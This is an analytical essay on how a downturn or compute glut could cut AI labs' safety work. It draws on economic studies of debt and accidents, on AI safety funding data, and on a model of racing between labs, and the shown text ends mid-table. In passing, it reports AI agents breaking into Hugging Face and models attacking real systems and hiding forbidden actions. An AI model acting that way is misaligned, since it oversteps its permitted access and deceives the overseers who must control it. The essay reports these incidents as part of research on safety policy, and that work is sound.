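This assumes that the firm must pay for any accident it causes. If courts make it pay only when it has been careless, taking the precaution frees it from liability. The precaution then saves 10% of the firm's assets on average, so a firm with as little as $40 million would take it. A negligence rule can therefore work better for poorer firms, as long as courts can tell what a careful firm would have done.

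Governments can also require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that both requirements may exclude firms whose work would have been worth the risk. He also found that compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, but less careful if insurers can't. An insurer can check whether a lorry has working brakes much more easily than whether a company has tested an AI model well enough.

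Any firm, even the richest, is judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough. A firm in financial trouble becomes judgment-proof at a lower level of harm.

### When a good name is worth protecting

A firm that cuts corners saves money now but may lose customers when they find out. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can make cutting corners more attractive, because owners who expect to lose the firm soon have less to gain from customers' future trust. Customers who understand this may doubt an indebted firm's promises of quality from the start.

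Maksimovic and Titman also found that debt can have the opposite effect if the firm's assets would sell for a lot in a liquidation. Suppose a firm could cheat its customers to make an extra $15 million, then close and sell its buildings for $50 million, making $65 million in all. If it keeps its good name and carries on, it will be worth either $90 million or $30 million with equal chance, or $60 million on average. An owner with no debts would cheat and close. But if the firm owes $50 million, cheating and closing leaves the owner only $15 million, while carrying on gives an even chance of $40 million or nothing, worth $20 million on average, so the owner does better by keeping quality up.

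A data-centre company with valuable power connections might be in that position. An AI lab is less likely to be, because so much of its value lies in staff who can leave.

All of this depends on customers noticing what they are getting. Safety is arguably an airline's most important quality, but airlines rarely compete on it openly. The economist Savage attributes this to market failures that leave mainstream airlines offering much the same level of safety.

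### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines are a good test of whether this happens in practice, because many have lost money and their accidents are hard to hide. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, comparing each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) the year before. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking lower profits caused by an accident for the accident's cause. The comparison also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline.

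A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a fairly typical difference between airlines, was associated with about 7% fewer accidents. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. On its own, this result is only just distinguishable from chance, but it became stronger when Rose compared each airline's better and worse years. The same airline became less safe after its profits fell, which can't be explained by some airlines having managers who are good at both profits and safety, unless the airline's management had changed too.

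The link was strongest at smaller airlines. When Rose compared each airline with itself over time, the same increase in margin went with about a fifth fewer accidents at the smallest airlines, with no clear effect at the largest. Accidents were too rare to establish that size matters, so Rose also looked at incidents, meaning hazards that didn't end in an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Incidents were almost 30 times as common as accidents. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while at the largest airlines higher profits went with more reports. Airlines may differ in how honestly they report incidents, but if struggling airlines hid more of theirs, the true effect at small airlines would be larger than the measured one.

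Rose suggested that regulators might watch the largest airlines more closely, leaving those airlines less room to vary their safety spending, or that large airlines might find it easier to raise money.

Earlier researchers, including Devra Golbe in 1986, had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. They had only a few years of data, all from the period when the government controlled fares and routes. Accidents were so rare that a study of that size could easily miss an effect of 7%. When Rose split the longer record into ten-year periods, the estimates kept the same sign but became twice as uncertain. Golbe's result is therefore only weak evidence that airlines' finances don't affect their accident rates.

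A later study by Peter Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their profits were either much higher or much lower than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Airlines near their targets may have made small cuts to reach them. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety gets steadily worse as a company gets poorer, although a company far below its target isn't necessarily close to bankruptcy.

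Another study supports the idea that the threat of failure itself affects safety. According to *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), Georges Dionne and colleagues found in 1997 that debt affected accident rates only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. At that point, owners have the most reason to gamble, and lenders would get most of the benefit from any improvement.

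Bankruptcy may be less harmful to quality than the months before it. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, Phillips and Sertsios (2013) found that American airlines mishandled more bags and arrived late more often when they were in financial distress, but that quality recovered somewhat once they were in bankruptcy. Debt overhang can explain this. Under Chapter 11 an airline stops paying many of its old debts, and its future owners can expect to benefit from its reputation. However, an airline might neglect baggage handling and punctuality without neglecting safety.

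### Debt and injuries at work

The largest body of evidence concerns workplace injuries, which are common enough for studies to detect small effects. Cohn and Wardlaw used an official survey of American workplaces from 2002 to 2009, with about 44,000 yearly records from 25,000 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. On average, 4.1 of every 100 workers were injured or became ill from their work each year.

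When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, its injury rate the next year was 5.6% higher. At a company with 1,000 workers, that is about two more injuries a year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that these effects are larger than existing estimates of how fines from safety inspectors affect injuries. Injuries rose after the debt did, not before, so companies probably weren't borrowing to pay for accidents.

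A company might borrow more for some other reason that also makes work dangerous, such as a rush to expand, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for sudden changes in cash that were unrelated to safety.

- In 2004 the American government let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Companies with foreign profits got a windfall.
- When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, companies that happened to have a lot of debt coming due had to find cash to repay it. They had arranged those loans years earlier, before anyone expected the crisis.
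- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, then fell. Oil producers had more or less money to spend on their other businesses, such as factories that had nothing to do with oil.

The results broadly agreed. Injuries fell when companies got extra cash and rose when they lost it, especially at companies with a lot of debt. A typical improvement in cash flow would cut injuries by 8% to 12%. The oil comparison is the weakest because it covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies, but an alternative explanation would have to account for all three unrelated events.

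The injuries also seem to have cost the companies money. A substantially higher injury rate was associated with a 6% lower company value. So some companies were probably cutting safety work that would have paid for itself, as one would expect if they were short of cash or heavily in debt. Malcolm Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that companies with cash problems often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims", meaning claims that are hard to value or pay off over the long term.

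Lenders sometimes add to the pressure. Loans usually have covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt. If a company breaches one, the lender can demand its money back, and can use that threat to influence how the company is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries and illnesses increase after such breaches, and attributes this to cost-cutting imposed by lenders. Lenders can therefore make a company less safe even when they prevent its owners from making risky bets.

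In 2003, Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules, which seems to conflict with the other findings. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the sample was small and that the study didn't compare the same company over time. The study also counted violations rather than injuries. A company in financial trouble may maintain what inspectors check, because it can't afford the fines, and cut spending on what they don't.

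### Danger in a boom

Workplace injury rates tend to rise in booms, the opposite of what we would expect if extra cash made workplaces safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) looks for an explanation in American metal mines, where world markets set the price of the product regardless of how well any one mine is run.

A higher metal price gives a mine more money for new equipment, but it also means that stopping work for training or repairs costs more, because each hour of production is worth more. Charles and colleagues combined three decades of quarterly prices for 16 metals with each mine's injury reports and inspections. When a metal's price rose by 1%, injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15%, and safety violations rose by 0.13%. Even violations that inspectors blamed on negligence or wilful disregard became slightly more common.

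Charles and colleagues separated the two effects by studying companies that own several mines. If the price of copper rises, a company can move money from its copper mine to its gold mine, but an hour of work at the gold mine is worth no more than before. The mines that received money this way became safer. So having more money improved safety, but when the price of what a mine itself produced rose, the pressure to produce had a larger effect.

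By these estimates, a 30% fall in a metal's price would reduce injury rates by about 5%. That is a reason for some optimism about a slump in AI, because a company with too few customers has staff and machines to spare and loses fewer sales by testing carefully. But the study mostly concerns ordinary price changes. A mine that sells its metal for a bit less is in a very different position from one that can't pay its lenders, and a glut could put AI companies in either position.

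### Brakes and couplers in a depression

America's railroads had to pay for a large safety improvement during the collapse that put a quarter of their mileage into bankruptcy. In the early 1890s, workers still joined most freight cars by standing between them and guiding a metal link into place as the cars came together. Brakemen walked on the roofs of moving trains to turn brake wheels by hand. Technology that made both practices unnecessary already existed, but railroads had been slow to fit it to freight cars.

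The Safety Appliance Act, signed on 2 March 1893, required couplers that locked automatically, so nobody had to stand between the cars, and enough power brakes for the driver to control the train. Railroads had until 1 January 1898 to comply. According to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Safety Appliances on Cars*, a railroad that had met the requirements could refuse other companies' cars that had not. This gave railroads a strong incentive to comply, because freight cars often travelled over several companies' lines.

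The Philadelphia and Reading, one of the largest railroads, had gone bankrupt ten days before the Act became law, and many others followed. On 23 December 1897, nine days before the deadline, the Interstate Commerce Commission gave the railroads that had applied another two years, according to *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*, an entry in the Monthly Catalog of federal government publications. The Commission required these railroads to report on their equipment twice a year.

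Two years later, the railroad companies asked for another year. The commission gave them seven months, according to the Monthly Catalog's *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*. This moved the final deadline to 1 August 1900, two years and seven months after the original one.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* attributes the extensions to hard times, when railroads couldn't afford to take unequipped cars out of service. That is plausible for the first extension, because bankrupt railroads had trouble raising money for anything.

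But the industry had other reasons to delay. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) stresses that railroads hated the law and kept trying to weaken it, though it attributes the extension to Congress when the commission granted it. The fine was only $100 per violation. Adam Burns writes in *Railroads In The 1890s* that "the important roads petitioned," so the applicants weren't just the weakest companies.

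Hard times explain the second extension less well. By the end of 1899, most of the bankrupt railroads had completed their reorganisations and business was recovering. At the December hearing, railroad officials complained that compliance would cause delays and great expense, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Ask Still Further Time*. Pulling a freight car out of service costs much more when a customer is waiting for it than when it is standing empty. The depression probably explains much of why the railroads fell behind, but by 1899 their behaviour looks more like that of the mines in a boom.

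Railroads have also missed a safety deadline when there was no depression. Congress gave them until the end of 2015 to install systems that automatically brake a speeding train, then extended the deadline to at least 2018. ISHN's *Railroads get delay on safety system* reports that they blamed technical problems as well as tight budgets. Freight companies had already spent about $6 billion. When companies across a large industry are all late, they can tell the government that enforcing the law would halt service, whether or not they are short of money.

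The table shows what happened in the meantime to the death rates of trainmen, the workers who operated the trains. The figures come from Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, except those for other causes, which were calculated by subtraction.

| Deaths per 1,000 American trainmen a year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
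| Falling from cars or hitting overhead obstacles | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| All other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| **Total** | **8.52** | **6.45** | **7.35** |

Deaths from coupling fell by 31% between 1889 and 1895, despite the depression, and by another 35% by 1901. Some of the early drop may have been due to fewer trains and fewer new workers, but railroads were evidently also fitting the couplers before they had to. Deaths in the second row, which power brakes were meant to prevent by keeping men off the roofs, also fell.

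Deaths from all other causes rose by 62% between 1895 and 1901. The Act did nothing about most of those dangers, and they got worse as traffic recovered. Counting all causes, a trainman was more likely to die in 1901 than in the middle of the depression.

Trainmen still died because of the delay. Coupling and braking together killed 0.83 fewer trainmen per 1,000 in 1901 than in 1895. If meeting the original deadline had brought all of that improvement at once, it would have saved about two lives for every 1,000 trainmen over the two years and seven months of delay. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the improvement had already happened by 1898.

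### What goes first

These studies mostly measure injuries and accidents, not safety budgets. Cohn and Wardlaw found that few companies track what they spend on safety, so any ranking of the cuts involves some guesswork.

The safety work most vulnerable to cuts seems to be work that can be put off for a month without visible harm, such as replacing parts before they fail, extra training, and looking for problems nobody has noticed yet. Safety managers repeatedly told Cohn and Wardlaw that budgets were an obstacle. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, American investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

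Companies are more likely to postpone buying large safety equipment than to abandon it, at least if a law requires it. Once installed, the equipment is fairly safe from later cuts. A coupler that a railroad fitted in 1892 kept protecting workers after the railroad went bankrupt, as long as someone maintained it, whereas a training programme does not protect workers hired after it ends.

Firms short of money are also less likely to neglect work that an inspector can check, which would explain both Filer and Golbe's result and the steadier record of the largest airlines. Inspection doesn't protect this work completely, since the mines broke more rules when they were busy and the railroads got the rules postponed. Visibility to customers seems to help less than one might hope. Airlines in distress lost more bags, even though passengers notice a lost bag immediately.

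### How far this applies to AI

Rose could detect a 7% change in accident rates because the airlines in the study had about 980 accidents between them, a total that chance typically moves by only about 3%. If an industry has 20 serious accidents, chance moves the total by about 22%, which would hide a 7% change. AI companies may have plenty of minor failures to count, but the accidents people worry about most are rare or haven't happened yet. A lab could therefore cut its safety work substantially and see no change in its record for years, and its managers might sincerely conclude that the work had been unnecessary.

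Many of the people an AI accident could hurt would be neither employees nor customers. Workers can demand higher pay for a dangerous job, and passengers can choose another airline. Someone whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack has no such influence over the company that made the model, except perhaps by suing it. That makes Shavell's theory especially relevant to AI, but the injury and airline studies hardly test it, because most of the harms they cover are small enough for the company or its insurer to pay for.

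Most of the effects in these studies are modest, between about 5% and 20%, but the effect at AI companies may be larger. Aviation regulators decide how often an airline must inspect its planes and how much training its pilots need, and they can ground an airline that falls short. A struggling airline can therefore cut only what it spends above that minimum. Rules for AI are newer and leave much more of the testing to each company's judgement, so a struggling lab can cut more.

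## How AI safety work is paid for and what a bust would cut

Outsiders know little about how much safety work AI companies pay for, and so how much they could cut. No frontier lab appears to publish what it spends on safety in a year, how many people do the work or what share of its compute they get. Charities also pay for a good deal of safety work and are more open about it.

### Who pays now

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the small grant-making platform Manifund keeps up to date, lists the main charitable funders. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

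| Millions of dollars for AI safety | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |

The total more than triples, from about $570 million to about $1.85 billion, and over half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field, slightly more than the $351 million it committed to the same work in all of 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).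 (The table's $409 million for 2025 instead adds up the public grants of two of its funds.) Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend).

Governments' open grants are smaller. The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, has a little over £27 million, and some of that comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. AI Forge, an American programme, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year. Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers compute worth $250 million over five years.

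Labs have also paid outside researchers through a joint fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 with several charities and a little over $10 million. The remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Manifund found no new grants in 2026. AI companies' sales grew extremely fast in those years, so a bust can't explain why the fund is running down.

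Customers pay for safety work through the price of the product. A bank that buys an AI system wants it to keep account details private and ignore instructions from strangers, and the bank may ask for evidence of this before signing a contract.

The labs' own safety budgets could easily be larger than all the charitable money. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion on purchases and leases over the next year. If its safety researchers got 1% of that, they would have about $707 million, more than all the charities in the table gave in 2025. A lab could therefore cut its safety spending by as much as a major charity's whole budget without anyone outside seeing it.

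### What a lab would probably cut first

Safety work is more likely to survive a cash shortage if the people who pay the lab want it. Reliability work is the clearest example, because customers leave when a model gives them wrong answers. Monitoring for misuse also helps sales, though less directly, because a lab whose model helps criminals can lose business customers and end up in court.

Research on controlling much more capable future models is harder to sell. If it succeeds, everyone benefits, including the lab's competitors, and the benefit may come after the lab has gone bankrupt. Outside testing may reassure customers, but it can also find a problem that delays a release, and almost no one has a commercial reason to pay for a delay.

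So delay would probably go first. A lab that used to test each model for six weeks can test the next one for four, and it gets two more weeks of sales without dismissing anyone or announcing anything. Compute for long-term research would be next, because managers can move it to another team within a few months. After that I would expect cuts to outside testing that no law, contract or public agreement requires. (Six large American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, which may protect some of it.)

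Labs might cut researchers' compute before their jobs, because dismissals cost severance pay and make the news, and a lab would struggle to rehire good people later. But a researcher without compute for experiments can do little useful work and may leave anyway.

A glut could reverse part of this order. If a lab has lost customers and can't sublet its spare GPUs, giving them to safety researchers costs it little more than the electricity. Those researchers might get more compute in a slump than in the boom, though only until the lab sublet the GPUs or ran out of cash.

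### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

The best-documented dispute over safety compute happened during the boom. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team, who said it never came close to receiving that share. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of compute budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests, even though its total budget was far below the promised level. The team published one substantial set of experiments, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back more ambitious work.

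The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so people to other teams. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost influence after Altman returned, but one said it had existed from the start.

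A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI told American senators in a 2024 letter that the promise covered safety work across the whole company, so one team's share couldn't show whether OpenAI had kept it. That may be true, but OpenAI made the promise when it announced that team, and it has not published the company-wide figures needed to check.

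One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the wording meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest at the end. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% or 2% and still been on schedule when it closed the team.

Waiting would also have made the promise much easier to keep, because "secured to date" fixes the amount at the level of July 2023. Suppose a lab promises 20 of its 100 units of compute, and its total then triples every year. Those 20 units would be less than 7% of its compute after one year and less than 1% after three. A lab that expects that kind of growth will be tempted to let the researchers wait.

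This happened without a shortage of money. OpenAI had a very successful product, and each GPU it gave to long-term research was one it couldn't use for customers or the next model. A bust would add lack of money as a reason to refuse GPUs for this research, although it might also make GPUs less scarce.

### Departures and reorganisations in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has continued to disband its safety teams. It closed a team preparing for AGI in October 2024, when the team's leader resigned, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to The Next Web. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the latter team's seven employees moved to other teams. Mission Alignment's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone, so some of its work may not have been safety research in the narrower sense.

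The change in August 2026 was more serious. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and divided its duties among other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several senior staff who left around then, including the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and the former leader of Mission Alignment.

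OpenAI described the change as a closer integration of safety with research, Calcalist reports, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that better technology needed "more robust" safeguards. The argument has some merit. Superalignment was a separate team, so managers could deny it compute without slowing other work. A safety researcher who works on the next product is harder to ignore. The danger is that a manager responsible for both safety and the launch date can compromise safety without anyone else's agreement.

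These reports don't attribute the changes to a lack of cash. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company reasons to simplify its structure and to look fast-moving. The August changes came two months before the credit scare of October. They suggest that a lab's safety teams can be short-lived even in good times, but they are weak evidence of how many people still do safety work. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024.

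In December 2026, Anthropic changed direction in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. There is no good reason to read the change as a cut. The team used to aim mainly at a full explanation of a model's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the previous year it moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

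The reasons for the shift are technical. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches fewer problems. Anthropic therefore wants tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Its models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and interpretability can help investigators work out why. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year earlier. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion from its share sale about two weeks before the announcement, and its shift had begun long before the sale.

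A drawback of the change is that fewer people will work on a complete explanation. But it should make the team less likely to be cut in a bust, because a lab that relies on interpretability to monitor its products would struggle to do without the people who build the monitors.

### Donors who own AI shares

Charities might seem a good backup for struggling labs. Unfortunately, much of their money comes from the same boom.

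Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, included Moskovitz, the programmer Jaan Tallinn, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a Swiss foundation now called Macroscopic. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt funds Schmidt Sciences, one of the smaller funders in the table. Including the OpenAI Foundation, which owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, organisations with a past or present stake in a frontier lab account for about 77% of the money expected in 2026. How much Anthropic stock the early investors still hold is mostly not public. Some of Coefficient Giving's money also comes from other donors, who gave over $200 million in 2025 across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

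Suppose a donor has $10 billion, half of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% each year. The donor has already promised $300 million of next year's giving to existing projects.

| | Before the crash | AI shares halve | AI shares halve, other assets fall by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Giving at 5% | $500 million | $375 million | $325 million |
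| Left for new grants | $200 million | $75 million | $25 million |

Total giving falls by 25% in the first crash and 35% in the second, but new grants fall by 63% and 88%. This most hurts organisations that don't exist yet and those whose grants are about to end. The donor could protect them by giving away 6.7% of the remaining wealth in the first crash, or 7.7% in the second. Many donors who think the next few years are critical might do that.

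The OpenAI Foundation faces a different risk, that it might not find buyers for its shares. At an OpenAI valuation of $850 billion, its stake would be worth about $220 billion. The $250 million for AI safety is only about a tenth of 1% of that, so halving the share price would barely affect the safety budget. Selling the shares might be harder, because in a bust OpenAI could be trying to raise money from the same investors.

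The wealth that Anthropic and its employees have pledged is larger and even less settled. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes a company fund with 5% of the shares, plus shares pledged by employees and Anthropic's matching gifts. TechCrunch valued all this at about $156 billion when the stock traded near $95. On 24 November, CNA's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) reported a price below $83, at which the total would have been less than $137 billion. On 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), the stock briefly reached $124.17, which would have made the total about $204 billion, and then fell almost 8%.

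The value of the pledges thus rose by about $68 billion in ten days, more than 35 times what all the funders in the table together expect to give to AI safety in 2026. A sensible charity would not hire people based on pledges whose value changes that much so quickly.

Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety, either, and global health and animal welfare charities also hope for a share. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own stock, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, but the company's filing calls those pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) notes that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. If prices collapse before then, most of this money will be lost before anyone can spend it.

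One partial safeguard is that when Coefficient Giving invests in private AI or biosecurity companies, it now gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. It does this to keep its policy grants free of a conflict of interest, but the practice also means that a fall in the value of those shares would hurt the malaria charity instead of AI safety groups.

### When FTX collapsed

The closest precedent is the failure of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had started the FTX Future Fund that February to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had committed about $132 million by the end of June. When FTX failed, the fund's whole staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many grants it had promised.

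Some organisations also had to consider returning money from FTX, because it had been using its customers' deposits. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a charity group that included the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, later agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million.

FTX's collapse also hurt people who had never dealt with it. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants in the area while it decided how much stricter to be. Some people, perhaps hundreds, had left good jobs to start safety projects with the new money, though nobody seems to have counted them. When that money disappeared, more people were competing for roughly the same amount of funding as before it arrived.

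A fall in AI shares would be less severe in some ways. Charities would keep money they had already received, and many donors would lose part of their wealth instead of one losing everything. But the sums are much larger now, and organisations are expanding quickly to use them. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers and makes small grants, grew from 6 people to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. Coefficient Giving has encouraged strong grantees to spend more on salaries and compute, partly to prepare for new donors, but the grantees will still owe those salaries if the donors don't appear.

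In 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, warned that the wealth of many AI safety donors rises and falls with AI shares. Todd argued that a crash would probably hit their other investments too, so their capital might halve. Todd used option prices to estimate a 15% chance that Nvidia's shares would fall by more than half within a year. A reader who used a different measure from the options market got about 5%. Either estimate is high enough that a charity with one year of savings ought to plan for a crash.

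Todd expected funding to tighten less than it did after FTX collapsed, but he worried about reputation as well as money. People who had warned about powerful AI could look as if they had fallen for a bubble, and new laws might be harder to pass for several years. Low morale could then make all these problems worse.

Todd argues that a crash would probably come with slower AI progress, which would at least give safety researchers more time. Some donors deliberately hold AI shares for this reason. They will have more to give if AI advances quickly and less if it doesn't, which roughly matches how much they would want to give in each case.

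A compute glut could make that hedge fail. If overbuilding drove share prices down while one or two rich labs used the cheap chips to train much stronger models, donors would have the least money when AI was advancing fastest. This combination is fairly specific and may not last more than a year or two, but it is a serious risk for anyone relying on the hedge.

### What would get cheaper

Cheaper compute would also lower safety researchers' costs. Suppose a research group spends $10 million a year, $4 million of it on renting GPUs. If rental prices halve, it can run the same experiments for $8 million in total, so it could lose a fifth of its funding without cutting any work. A policy group that spends nearly everything on salaries would save little.

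Outside researchers could also run experiments that only labs can now afford, such as training many versions of a model to see which methods make it deceptive. They would mostly have to use open-weight models, because cheap GPUs wouldn't give them access to labs' private models. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the private ones, so they are good enough for many experiments.

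Safety work may be limited more by a shortage of people than of chips. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main constraint is staff time. A bust would put experienced engineers and researchers on the job market, and some of them would be good at safety work. Those still employed at labs would also give up less by leaving if their unvested shares (which they get only by staying) had lost most of their value.

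They could move into safety work only if someone had money to hire them. In a crash, a charity with two years of spending in cash or government bonds could hire people it could not have afforded in 2026. A charity with its reserves in AI shares would be cutting staff at the same time.

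## How a glut changes the pressure to race

A lab with plenty of money may still cut its safety work because it fears a rival will get ahead. A glut could change how many rivals a lab has, how close they are, and how much it would lose by coming second. Some of these changes would increase the pressure to race and others would ease it.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

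A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two labs have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, both know this, and e is 0.5. If the stronger lab chose complete safety, the weaker lab could win with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning that way would be worth about 0.8 to the weaker lab, while letting its rival win would be worth 0.5, so it would cut safety. The stronger lab would then cut its own safety to get back in front.

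The cutting stops when the stronger lab's safety level is 0.4. To win, the weaker lab would have to cut its own level to just below 0.2, and winning would then be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the stronger lab win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the weaker lab gains nothing by cutting further. The stronger lab wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. Both labs would have preferred the stronger one to win with complete safety, which would have been worth 1 to the stronger lab and 0.5 to the weaker one, instead of 0.4 and 0.2.

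In general, when every team knows every team's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team, Δ, divided by e. Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed cases in which teams know less.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, small µ | Chance of disaster, large µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | 0 |
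| Only their own, x | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n+1)k) | kⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) + (µ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ) |

Here k = en − e + 1, and µ counts as large if it is at least en in the first row, k in the second, and e in the third.

The first row is the easiest to derive. If a team slightly lowers its safety level, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en).

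More enmity between teams does not lower the danger in any of the three cases. A larger µ makes the race safer, because skill matters more and skimping on safety helps a team less. If µ is close to zero, teams take no precautions.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous if teams know everyone's capability, or if they know no one's, not even their own. If each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on µ. With e and µ both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. With µ at 10 instead, the same increase lowers the chance from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

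The most surprising result is that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, because a team that knows a rival is just behind has a good reason to spend less effort on safety.

### Running a glut through the model

AI labs publish test results and sell their models, so the case where every lab's capability is known is the closest to reality. In the table, a smaller µ means the labs are more evenly matched. The values of µ and e are invented, so the direction of each change matters more than the percentages.

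| Situation | Labs | µ | e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the glut | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
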